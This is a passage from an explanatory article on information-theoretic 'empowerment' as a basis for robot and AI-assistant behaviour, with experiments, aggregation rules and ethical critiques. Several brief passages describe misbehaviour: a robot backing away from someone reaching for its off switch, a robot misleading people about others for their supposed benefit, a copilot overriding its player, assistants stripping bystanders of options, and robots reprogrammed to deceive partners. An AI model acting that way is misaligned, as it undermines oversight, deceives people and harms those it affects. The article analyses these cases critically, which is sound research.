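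The result in the fourth row can occur with an ordinary robot. At a quarter of full health, the player's five moves are worth 0.50 bits, and half of that is 0.25, which is less than the companion's 0.4. The companion in the dungeon sacrificed itself for a player with one health point, so the values in that scene must have favoured the player. But the example shows that a weighted sum can give the least protection to people who can do the least, such as bedridden people.

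Dividing each quantity by its maximum would solve the problem in the third row. The healthy player and the ten-bit companion would both score 1, so the weights of 0.5 and 0.2 would favour the player. For the wounded player, the designer has to choose which maximum to use. If it is the maximum for a healthy player, the wounded player scores about 0.2 and the companion still lets them die. If it is the maximum for the player's present state, the wounded player scores 1 and the companion saves them, but the companion has no reason to prevent injuries because they no longer lower the score.

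Salge and Polani consider a weighted sum the straightforward solution, but they ask whether any particular trade-off would be arbitrary, and they do not propose weights for a real robot. They expect one bit of human empowerment to be worth more than one bit of transfer empowerment, without saying how much more.

### The long-horizon conjecture

Salge and Polani suggest that a robot with a long enough horizon could maximise human empowerment alone. They conjecture that such a robot would look after itself for the person's sake. They also expect it to respond to the person, because doing so carries the effects of the person's actions further into the world. The other two quantities would then be stand-ins for benefits that a short horizon leaves out.

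If this is right, nobody has to choose weights for the trade-off any more. In the scratch example, the robot might calculate that saving the world's robots would prevent many worse injuries later, and accept the scratch for people's sake.

The dodging companion can illustrate the argument in numbers. Suppose it considers only the player's empowerment, but looks far enough ahead to include a possible second attack, which would kill the player unless the companion was there to prevent it. If the companion dodges now, the player has 2.0 bits at the end whether or not the second attack comes. If it shields the player and dies, the player has 2.3 bits, reduced in proportion to the chance q of another attack:

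2.3 × (1 − q).

Dodging is better when q is above about 13%. The companion preserves itself if the player is likely to need it again, and otherwise sacrifices itself to spare the player a small loss. If dodging would kill the player at once, the player would be left with zero bits, so the companion shields the player no matter how many bits its own body is worth. The result for the fourth row of the table is also correct, since any chance of keeping a badly wounded player alive is better than none.

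These results are attractive, but Salge and Polani offer the conjecture without a proof or a simulation, and it cannot hold in every case. A robot with an identical spare in the cupboard adds little to its owner's future options, so long-horizon human empowerment would give it little reason to take care of itself. That may be right for a tool, but it shows that self-preservation would depend on circumstances the robot has to judge correctly.

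A long horizon also causes practical difficulties. Salge told Quanta Magazine that the method had not yet been put on a real robot mainly because channel capacity is hard to calculate far ahead in a rich environment. Salge and Polani list several shortcuts. One keeps only the action sequences with the most distinct results and builds longer sequences from those. Another samples sequences at random, but works well only where outcomes are certain and do not spread out too much. Neither helps with the forward model, which would have to predict what a person will need months from now. If the horizon is long enough, differences between states can disappear altogether, as in the maze where every cell is eventually within reach.

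Another obstacle is that the standard formula fixes each sequence of actions at the start, which engineers call open-loop control. This makes little difference over one or two steps, but over many steps people get most things done by watching what happens and adjusting.

Suppose a person and a robot meet head-on in a corridor two lanes wide. The robot moves into one lane or the other at random, and the person's final sensor reading registers only whether they got past. If the person can see which lane the robot has taken, they can get past whenever they choose, and the channel capacity is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If they have to pick a lane in advance, the robot blocks them half the time and the capacity falls to 0.32 bits. The standard calculation gives 0.32 bits, so it would greatly understate how well people cope with a robot that moves aside.

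The conjecture depends on the reactions that fixed sequences leave out. A robot is useful over a long period because it responds to what people do, and they respond in turn. Even the calculation with the second attack assumes that a surviving companion would notice the attacker and act. Salge and Polani conclude that modelling empowerment with reactive sequences would be important. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues later used a form that does this for human empowerment, but someone would still have to show that a robot maximising it takes care of itself and does as it is asked.

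## One robot and several people

Asimov's First Law protects every human being, but the 2017 proposal models one person and one robot. A robot on a hospital ward would also need a list of the people to consider, a model of what each of them can do and perceive, and a rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

Such conflicts are hard to avoid. Salge and Polani noted a limit on sharing control between a person and a robot. The same limit applies to two people at one door, and no robot can give both of them full control of the door.

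The designer's choice of whose empowerment the robot considers can decide the outcome before the robot weighs one person against another. The companion in the dungeon game shot enemies freely because its formula gave their empowerment no weight. A robot's formula would likewise give no weight to the empowerment of anyone the designer left out.

### When only the user counts

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how a robot that serves only its owner affects a bystander. They simulated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, where a user and a bystander each walked to their own goal and got a new one after reaching it. The assistant learned by trial and error to keep the user's empowerment high, and its reward did not include the bystander's empowerment.

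The team estimated empowerment as the information that an agent's first move carries about its position three steps later, with everyone else moving at random. This is simpler than channel capacity because it requires no search for the best distribution of actions. They counted a layout as disempowering if the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. For comparison, the team trained assistants to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Each row of the table covers 100 randomly generated layouts.

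| What the assistant can do | Disempowering layouts when it maximises the user's empowerment | Disempowering layouts when it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant could have moved the box but left it there because the user had nothing to gain from that corner.

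The last row favors empowerment over goal inference. The assistant that inferred goals repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moves at random, so the assistant using it had less reason to stop them. This explanation fits the numbers, but the team offered it as a hypothesis.

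These percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The program that generated the layouts looked for cramped starting positions for the user and put boxes beside them, and on a grid of 25 cells, a box moved out of one person's way easily ends up in another's. Disempowerment was also measured against a random assistant, which would sometimes free the boxed-in bystander by luck. An assistant that leaves the box alone therefore counts as disempowering the bystander, even though having no assistant would have been no better. Still, the experiments show that an assistant can take options from one person by helping another, even when nothing in its reward favours harm.

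### Adding up the bits

The simplest fix is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 further layouts, in which people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward, but the user collected less.

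The team weighted both people equally and acknowledged that there is no objectively right answer about whom to prioritise. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them can do, which the team thought might be unrealistic.

A robot that sums people's empowerment in bits, with equal weights, counts an extra option for more when the person has few options. Going from 1 option to 2 adds log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while going from 100 to 101 adds log₂ (101/100) ≈ 0.014 bits, so the extra option counts about 70 times as much for the person who has only one.

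This preference for people with few options has a limit. If the robot added up logarithms of income, no gain to others could offset one person's income falling to zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Empowerment can't fall below zero, so the death of a person with 3 bits lowers the total by exactly 3 bits. If four others each double their options as a result, they gain 4 bits in total, and the robot accepts the death.

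A robot could instead maximise the empowerment of whoever has the least. It would refuse this bargain, because the lowest value would fall from 3 bits to 0. But it would also strip any number of people of most of their options to give the worst-off person slightly more. And if somebody's empowerment is zero whatever the robot does, the rule gives no guidance about anyone else unless it breaks ties by comparing the next-lowest value.

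A floor on each person's empowerment avoids the first of these problems. Suppose the robot may not let anyone fall below 1 bit, and chooses the permitted action that gives people the most bits in total. Like Asimov's First Law, this floor is a prohibition that rules out few actions. It still lets the robot cut someone from a thousand options to two (1 bit) if others gain enough. When the robot can save only one of two drowning people, every action lets someone fall below the floor, so the designer needs another rule.

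### An aggregate that limits the trade

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a compromise between adding bits and protecting the worst-off. They replaced channel capacity with a measure based on goals. Let V(g) be the probability that a person attains goal g when they pursue it, given their limited rationality and what other people do. Then

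X_h = Σ V(g)^ζ, summed over the goals that person h might have, and

U = −(Σ X_h^(−ξ))^η, summed over all the people.

X_h is the effective number of goals the person can attain, and log₂ X_h is their power in bits. U is the robot's score for one moment. The robot looks for actions that lead to a high total score over time, with later moments counting for less.

The exponent ζ, which was 2 in the experiment, rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, someone who can have either of two things for certain has X = 2. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results at 50% each, has X = 4 × 0.5² = 1. The exponent η, set slightly above 1, discourages the robot from reducing power at one time to increase it at another.

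Fairness between people depends on ξ. When ξ is 1 and η is left out, each person subtracts 1/X from the score, which is 1 for a person with one option, 0.5 for two options and 0.01 for a hundred. Giving more options to a person who already has two therefore always adds less than 0.5, and the score loses 0.5 when someone else goes from two options to one. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 so that no gain to one person who already has a binary choice can make up for taking away someone else's last binary choice.

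The table applies the four rules to three invented bargains. All outcomes are certain. A dead person has only one possible outcome, so their empowerment is 0 bits.

| Would the robot accept? | Sum of bits | Worst-off person | Floor of 1 bit, then sum | Heitzig and Potham, ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five people with 3 bits dies, and the other four rise to 4 bits | Yes (15 to 16) | No (3 to 0) | No | No (−0.63 to −1.25) |
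| One of nine people with 3 bits dies, and the other eight rise to 7 bits | Yes (27 to 56) | No (3 to 0) | No | Yes (−1.13 to −1.06) |
| A person with 1 bit gains 0.1 bits, and four others fall from 3 bits to 1.2 | No (13 to 5.9) | Yes (1 to 1.1) | No | No (−1.00 to −2.21) |

The second bargain gets through because the guarantee covers only a single beneficiary. In a 2026 follow-up, Heitzig and Potham derive the aggregate from a list of axioms and prove a general version. If everyone starts with 1 bit, gains to k other people cannot outweigh the loss of one person's last bit as long as

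k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

ξ must be about 10 to protect one person against a thousand others, and about 33 to protect one against eight billion. But as ξ rises, the aggregate approaches the worst-off rule. Once ξ reaches about 14, the robot would accept the third bargain, taking most of four people's options to give the worst-off person only a tenth of a bit. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

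Their robot also maximises "softly", picking better actions more often but not always the best one. They want this because any measure of power will miss something, and pushing a flawed measure to its limit is dangerous. The drawback is that the robot will sometimes choose badly. With the settings of their experiment, a robot offered the first bargain, with lasting results, would still accept it about one time in 46.

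The sum also runs over a fixed list of people. Keeping the list fixed matters because everyone on it subtracts something from the score, so adding a person always lowers the score and removing one always raises it. Removing the dead from the list would therefore reward the robot for killing. Births would count as losses if newborns were added and the robot had any influence over whether they were born. The follow-up paper predicts similar problems, over population ethics and who counts as human, when such systems operate on a very large scale.

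Having several people in the model gives the robot another questionable incentive. Heitzig and Potham expect that it might mislead people about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would leave them stuck in a situation that is bad for everyone. They suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts, but say it is unclear whether such deception is undesirable, since the robot would use it only to increase human power overall.

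None of this has been seriously tested. The 2025 paper reports one learning experiment, on a small grid with one robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. That result is useful for the measure of individual power, but an experiment with only one person could not test whether the aggregate is fair. The 2026 paper contains proofs and small worked cases and leaves experiments to a companion paper.

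### The aggressor

All of these rules have trouble when one person attacks another. Suppose an attacker and a victim stand on open ground, each with five possible moves, or 2.32 bits of empowerment. The robot can pin the attacker down or do nothing. If the attack is certain to come and to kill, pinning the attacker leaves the attacker with 0 bits and the victim with 2.32, and doing nothing leaves the reverse. The sum is the same, the worst-off person has 0 bits either way, both choices break the floor, and Heitzig and Potham's aggregate is also tied. If there is any chance that the attacker will relent, doing nothing scores higher on average.

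The tie follows from anonymity, an axiom in the 2026 paper that seems fair. It makes the score depend only on how many people have each level of power, not on who they are, so a robot that follows it cannot favor someone because they are the victim.

The robot can still protect the victim when doing so removes few of either person's options. If it steps between the two people, each loses one move and keeps 2.00 bits, for a total of 4.00. If it leaves them alone, the expected total is 4.64 − 2.32q, where q is the chance of a fatal attack, so a robot that maximises the total steps in once q exceeds about 28%. A longer horizon also favours protecting the victim, because a person whom the robot holds for a minute gets their options back and a dead person does not. But the robot would have the same reasons to block a victim who was about to strike back in self-defence.

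Much then depends on how well the robot predicts an attack. Heitzig and Potham's robot is designed to form no beliefs about what people want, and to average over all the goals they might have. Unless its model of human behaviour makes up for this, it would underestimate the danger from a man with a knife whose intention is obvious to the people around him.

A designer could instead have the robot give less weight to the empowerment of anyone who is about to take away another person's options. That rule would apply to a mugger, but also to a surgeon or a police officer making an arrest. To tell them apart, the robot would need information about consent, lawful authority and who started a fight, none of which empowerment measures.

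Heitzig and Potham expect, again without formal analysis, that their robot would be even more reluctant to give people the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves, because it is averse to inequality. In their 2026 paper, they also acknowledge that they did not investigate how people can affect one another's power, and they call for game theory and empirical work on real, imperfectly rational people to fill the gap.

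## Tests with people, robots and software assistants

Salge and Polani tried their proposal only on simulated figures, mainly because it required a lot of computation. Salge described this problem to Quanta Magazine but was optimistic about faster methods. Researchers have since tested parts of the idea on people who crossed a simulated room, landed a simulated spacecraft or wrote code.

### The cost of looking ahead

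A robot choosing among five moves must check a person's 9.8 million ten-step sequences for each move, about 49 million in total. If outcomes are uncertain and the robot simulates every sequence ten times, as Salge and colleagues did with their two discs, one decision takes about 490 million simulated runs. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, ten steps cover only one second. Looking two seconds ahead would take about 95 trillion sequences per move.

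In a simple world, much of the computation is redundant because many action sequences end in the same place. On the open grid, the person's ten-step sequences end in only 221 different cells, which gives 7.79 bits of empowerment, and a program can find those cells step by step without listing every sequence. In a kitchen, far fewer sequences end in exactly the same sensor reading. The 2013 follower robot avoided the problem by using a precomputed map of one room. For sensors and motors that vary continuously, Salge and Polani mention a fast method that treats the effects of actions as linear, with random noise added. This method suits a smoothly turning wheel better than a door that is either open or shut.

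Later researchers mostly estimated empowerment instead of calculating it exactly, often using neural networks trained on examples. A network can learn to guess which action a person took from the situations before and after it. The more accurate its guesses, the more the action must have affected what happened next. In theory this estimate never exceeds the true value, but a poorly trained network makes people look less empowered than they are. Other networks estimate "effective empowerment", which is the influence of what a person usually does rather than everything they could do. This makes longer horizons practical to compute, but it ignores options that a person never uses. Someone who always turns left at a fork has 1 bit of empowerment there but 0 bits of effective empowerment, so an assistant could block the right-hand path without lowering their effective empowerment.

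### How people experience a loss of control

The most direct evidence on how low empowerment feels comes from a driving game on a phone. In *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control*, Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013) asked twelve people to keep a car on a winding road. At each step the player could move the car left, right or not at all, so empowerment was at most log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Adding random jitter to the car's position reduced this to 0.49 bits, and adding a delay of ten steps (about a third of a second) as well reduced it to 0.06 bits. Everyone played each version for two minutes.

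Players made fewer errors and spent less time off the road at 1.58 bits of empowerment than in either of the other versions. Average frustration rose each time empowerment fell. Nine of the twelve players preferred the version with the most empowerment, and none preferred the one with the least. But they drove about equally badly at 0.49 and 0.06 bits, although empowerment was 87% lower in the second case. Trendafilov and Murray-Smith suggest that people adapt to very uncertain conditions by relying more on what they already know. As they lost control, some players moved their fingers more and others less.

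The experiment could not separate a dislike of low empowerment from a dislike of jitter and lag, which people find annoying anyway. A cleaner test would make "left" and "stay" do the same thing, which lowers empowerment to 1 bit without adding jitter. The game involved human empowerment but had no robot to protect it. *Information-theoretic Sensorimotor Foundations of Fitts' Law* (Trendafilov and Polani, 2019) later compared empowerment with different strategies for moving a hand to a target, but only in simulation.

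Salge's own group tested an intrinsically motivated robot with people, meaning one whose behaviour comes from a built-in measure instead of an assigned task. In *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn (2019) used predictive information, which is how much information a robot's past sensor readings carry about its future ones. It does not measure anybody's options, so the study tested none of the three quantities in the 2017 proposal. Participants perceived the robot as warmer but less intelligent than one that simply reacted to them. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) further examined how people perceive such a robot.

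### Crossing a room full of people

Human empowerment had its first substantial test among several people in a navigation simulator. Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot to cross a room in which five simulated people were walking to their own destinations. Its reward was

0.75 × (people's estimated empowerment) + 0.25 × (navigation reward).

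The navigation reward was 1 for arriving, with penalties for collisions and for coming within 20 centimetres of anyone. To estimate empowerment, the team drew a map around each person showing where neighbours were and how fast they were moving. Networks then estimated how much the person's choice of velocity could affect the map one step later.

The team compared the robot with four existing methods over 500 test scenarios. The closest competitor was SARL, a learned method whose reward had similar penalties but no empowerment. Both robots reached their goals 99% of the time and almost never hit anyone. In another comparison, the simulated people could not see the robot, so they never stepped aside for it.

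| Robot | Robot's travel time | People's travel time | Average distance from people | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | 10.9 s | 9.1 s | 0.43 m | 0.51 |
| SARL | 10.6 s | 10.7 s | 0.41 m | 0.77 |
| Invisible to people | 11.5 s | 9.1 s | 0.85 m | 0.73 |

The robot with the empowerment reward took 0.3 seconds longer than SARL but saved people an average of 1.6 seconds. They arrived as quickly as people who did not know a robot was there. The robot also moved more smoothly, with lower jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). In one scene it stopped to let three people pass, while SARL overtook two of them and forced the third to change course. Van der Heiden and colleagues explain that SARL had learned that people would get out of its way.

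Thirty volunteers then each steered one of the simulated people across the robot's path and rated the robot's social behaviour from 1 to 10. The empowerment robot got higher ratings than SARL and the robot trained to be invisible. This is encouraging, but the volunteers faced a shape on a screen that could not hurt them. The other simulated people all followed a rule that assumes everybody shares responsibility for avoiding collisions, but real crowds include people looking at their phones. The team also did not compare empowerment with a simpler reward for not delaying anyone, which might have produced the same behaviour.

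The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) lists a later method that rewards a robot for keeping the entropy of people's actions high. Entropy measures how varied the actions are, whether or not they affect anything, so it is a looser measure than empowerment.

### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant usually tries to work out what a person wants and then helps them get it. In *AvE*, Yuqing Du, Stas Tiomkin and colleagues, including Polani, proposed that an assistant could raise the person's empowerment without working out what they want. If heavy objects blocked a hallway, for example, the assistant would clear a path so that the person could walk wherever they liked.

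The team first simulated a person trapped by blocks in a corner or the centre of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. The table shows the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24 steps) | 100% (4.80) |
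| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Treats every cell as a possible goal | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |

Goal inference was faster when the assistant had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. When it guessed badly, it sometimes put a block on the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue, and neither moved again. An assistant trying to increase the person's empowerment would have had a reason to move the block. The comparison included only one person, and Yang and colleagues later showed that helping the user can take options away from a bystander.

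Du's team had people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. A software copilot, which was not given the flags' location, could override a command it rated clearly worse than the best alternative. One version of the copilot learned from landings and crashes alone, while the other also got a small bonus for human empowerment. Exact empowerment was too slow to compute during play, so the copilot estimated it by simulating ten random flights from the current position and measuring how widely their endpoints spread.

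Twenty people played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The bonus made the copilot steady the craft without being told to, which let players steer towards the flags.

The questionnaire gives less support to the claim that people gained control. Players rated their agreement that they had enough control at an average of 4.7 out of 7 when the copilot had the bonus and 3.6 when it didn't. This difference was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for having asked several questions. The only clear difference was that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier.

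The spread of endpoints is also a crude substitute for channel capacity. Two endpoints ten metres apart have a variance of 25, while five in a row, one metre apart, have a variance of 2. But if the player can reach each endpoint reliably, the channel capacity is only 1 bit for the two and 2.32 bits for the five. A strong gust of wind would widen the spread while reducing the player's control. In Lunar Lander, the measure also described the craft, which the player and copilot steered together, so a copilot could earn the bonus while ignoring the player. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered without landing. The study's success therefore depended on giving the bonus a small weight and adding a separate reward for landing.

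*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) presented a method intended to work in larger environments. The assistant learned to predict future situations both with and without knowing the person's latest action. A large difference between the two predictions meant that the action mattered. The assistant received a reward for making such differences large, and so for increasing the person's effective empowerment.

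On the grid with two blocks, the new method and the earlier one did about equally well in the end, but the earlier one learned faster. With more blocks, the earlier method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The team then ran tests in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate recorded play took the person's place.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Method from 2020 | Random assistant |
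|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment did best in every kitchen, but the random column shows that the alternatives were weak. Its gain over random help was between 21% and 40%. In one episode, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. This increased the effect of what the person had started, but it may not have been the quickest way to serve a meal.

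Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment, E, and the average reward, J, that a person obtains:

√E ≤ (β/e) J.

Here β describes how consistently the person chooses better actions, and e is about 2.718. The inequality holds when the assistant looks far enough ahead, every state is reachable, and the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. It sets a minimum for the average reward, so raising E raises that minimum but does not ensure that the actual reward rises. The assumption that goals are evenly spread is strong, since most people want to be in some places, such as the kitchen, more often than in others.

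Myers and colleagues acknowledge that their method could produce an assistant that discourages people from having children, because a family with a new baby has fewer places to go on holiday. Nobody wants such an assistant. The experiments used only simulated users, and Myers and colleagues warn that real ones may behave differently.

### A coding assistant that stops early

Some of the same researchers moved from games to programming. An assistant based on a large language model can suggest the next lines of a program, but when it suggests many lines, it often starts well and then makes a decision that belonged to the programmer. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant trained to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

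A choice cannot carry more information about the future than it contains, so the entropy of the programmer's next piece of text is an upper limit on that text's effective empowerment. Predictable text has low entropy, so a person who types it exerts little influence on the future. To build the training examples, the team cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate the probability of the text after each cut. They kept the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold they chose. They then trained the assistant to produce continuations of that length.

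This measures only how predictable the text is. A variable name may be hard to predict without affecting what the program does, and a common line of code may be easy to predict but wrong for the task. The model that estimated the probabilities was not given the problem the program was meant to solve. Another language model, rather than people, wrote the programs used for training.

The team first tested the assistant with a language model playing the programmer on 554 competition problems. With the smallest of three assistant models, the method more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative. Then 18 people worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, the trained model and the same model without the training, which was limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (pieces of words). Neither the participants nor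 the researcher knew which assistant was which.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use the trained assistant. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. People accepted a higher share of the trained assistant's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 compared with 21 from the other assistant. So the benefit came from fewer interruptions and less text to repair. The human study did not include an assistant trained only to make short suggestions, so brevity alone might explain the preference. These measures also do not show whether people wrote better programs.

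Ellis and colleagues tested only human empowerment. They warn that training an assistant to empower itself could produce a system that seeks power in general. The 2017 proposal deliberately includes a term for the robot's own empowerment.

How much people like an assistant may be a poor guide to whether it preserves their control in the long run. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real conversations with AI assistants, using "disempowerment" in a broader sense than a loss of channel capacity. Severe cases were a tiny share of conversations, but with so many users they still amounted to thousands of potentially disempowering interactions a day. Its researchers suspect that training for users' immediate satisfaction may work against their long-term empowerment. If they are right, a user's vote after fifteen minutes with a coding assistant is weak evidence of how that person will program after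 a year of using it. The 2026 study did not interview users, so we don't know how they experienced the loss.

### Robots that people can touch

No published test appears to have combined human, transfer and robot empowerment on a physical robot among people. The follower robot used only its own empowerment. The game companion that combined all three was software, as were the speaker and listener that learned with transfer empowerment in 2022.

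Recent papers on physical robots discuss control from the user's point of view. In *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026), blindfolded volunteers held the handle of a robot guide dog as it led them along slopes and curves, then rated how much control, safety, mental fatigue and frustration they had felt. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) cites earlier findings that people who need physical help value control over how a robot gives it, and can feel that a fully autonomous robot reduces their agency.

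In *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human–Robot Interaction*, Kille, Panchea and colleagues (2026) had people push a powered wheelchair under three conditions: no assistance, assistance that suppressed the natural variation in their movements, and assistance that preserved it. They concluded that preserving variation can support both performance and autonomy. Empowerment would give a partial reason to expect this, because a wheelchair that corrects every deviation leaves its user with fewer distinguishable results. The reason is only partial because variation that the user does not control adds nothing to channel capacity.

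The guide-dog experiment already has most of what a test of transfer empowerment would need. The researchers recorded how hard people pushed and pulled on the handle and varied how stiffly the robot responded. They could use these forces and the robot's movements to estimate how many bits of influence each stiffness setting gives the person, then check whether people feel more in control when that number is higher.

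## Reception in robot ethics, and the return of written rules

Robot ethicists appear to have said little about the 2017 proposal. Those who took it up were mostly engineers and computer scientists, who usually wanted empowerment for tasks such as navigation or coding assistance and did not address the argument about Asimov's laws. The most detailed criticism has come from designers of rival measures, such as Heitzig and Potham.

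Press coverage reached a wider audience but added little. Salge explained the idea in The Conversation, and Scientific American reprinted his article in July 2017. The publisher's press article and the Quanta Magazine interview also mostly relay Salge and Polani's own views. The philosophical case for and against the proposal therefore has to come largely from arguments about other subjects.

### Laws for the people who deploy robots

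In 2009 the American researchers Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed three laws of responsible robotics. In paraphrase:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it hands over control smoothly and keeps to the first two laws.

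A group of experts convened by Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council in 2010 went further in the same direction. Their five principles treat robots as tools and products, and explicitly make humans, not robots, the responsible agents. Designers should not make robots mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security. They should comply with existing law, including privacy law, make their products safe and secure, and not use a robot's appearance to deceive vulnerable users. Anyone should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

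Salge and Polani could reply that a manufacturer can use both empowerment and the British principles, because empowerment is a heuristic for behaviour and the principles are rules about responsibility. If a robot meets someone in a doorway, empowerment gives it a way to choose whether to step left, right or back. If the person gets hurt, the principles help settle who is responsible, which empowerment cannot do.

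This reply works less well against Murphy and Woods, whose second and third laws do concern behaviour. A hospital robot that responds to people according to their roles will treat a nurse's gesture differently from a visitor's. Transfer empowerment does not account for roles, so the designer would have to add them. A robot that backs away from someone reaching for its off switch may raise its own empowerment, but it breaks the third law's condition about handing over control.

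Empowerment also leaves a need for rules about responsibility, because people choose the robot's time horizon, sensors and weights, and decide whose options count. Any of these choices can determine who gets hurt. Under the British principles, people are responsible for them.

### Robots that simulate consequences

Alan Winfield, who helped write the British principles, also worked on robots that predict and compare the results of their actions. In 2014 he, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu reported tests with small wheeled robots. Before moving, one robot simulated each possible action and scored the predicted results for itself and for a second robot, which stood in for a person walking towards a hole. A collision scored as less bad than a fall, so the first robot moved into the second robot's path. When two robots standing in for people headed for the hole at once, the first robot sometimes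 switched back and forth between them, and in 14 of 33 runs it saved neither.

Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield later used the same approach to make a humanoid robot follow a version of Asimov's laws, again with a second robot in the human role. Like Salge and Polani's greedy robot, theirs predicted each action's outcome and compared the scores, rather than reasoning with sentences.

The two approaches differ in where the scores come from. Winfield's team told the robot which places were dangerous, whereas a robot guided by human empowerment could recognise that the hole was dangerous from the options a person would lose by falling in. But a designer who supplies the scores can include pain or humiliation, which empowerment misses. Winfield's team also showed physical robots rescuing physical stand-ins for people, and no one appears to have shown as much for the three empowerment quantities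 together.

Vanderelst and Winfield then showed how easily a programmer could corrupt such a machine. By changing how the robot scored outcomes, they made a helpful robot compete with its partner or mislead it. Guckelsberger and colleagues did much the same to their game companion by reversing a sign. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse and that robots need governance backed by law.

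### Whether more options are better

Human empowerment rests on the premise that a person is better off with more options. The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin questioned this in a 1982 essay, "Is More Choice Better than Less?" Choosing takes time and information and can be stressful. A person who can choose also becomes responsible for the choice, so other people can blame or pressure them. Once a prenatal test exists, for example, parents who decline it may have to justify themselves.

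Having an extra option can also put a person in danger. Robbers have less reason to threaten a shop assistant who cannot open the safe. Suppose the assistant can reach four distinguishable outcomes, and learning the combination adds a fifth. The assistant's empowerment rises from 2.00 to 2.32 bits. A robot that maximises this quantity would give the assistant the combination unless it predicted more than about a 14% chance that robbers would then kill the assistant. If it looked only a few seconds ahead, it would not predict a robbery and would give the assistant the combination.

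Salge and colleagues can reply that their corkscrew example claimed only that options are good *other things being equal*, whereas in Dworkin's cases the new option also brings worry, blame or danger. But a robot that maximises human empowerment will accept any drawback that the formula leaves out, including most of those on Dworkin's list. The defence is better for a robot that uses empowerment only to choose between equally good ways of doing a job, as Salge and Polani partly intended, because such a robot would seldom burden anyone with an unwanted choice.

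### Options, autonomy and capabilities

Having options is different from having autonomy. Dworkin described autonomy as people's capacity to reflect on their desires and to accept or change them in light of their deeper values. One of his examples is Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him.

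While Odysseus is tied to the mast, his empowerment is zero bits if the robot models only where he can go. A robot crew member guided by human empowerment would try to cut the ropes, unless it planned far enough ahead to account for the rocks. Transfer empowerment would also favour responding to his later signals. Both measures therefore work against his autonomous decision to be tied up. Manipulation can also reduce a person's autonomy without changing their empowerment, as when an advertiser manipulates someone into a purchase but leaves every other product within reach.

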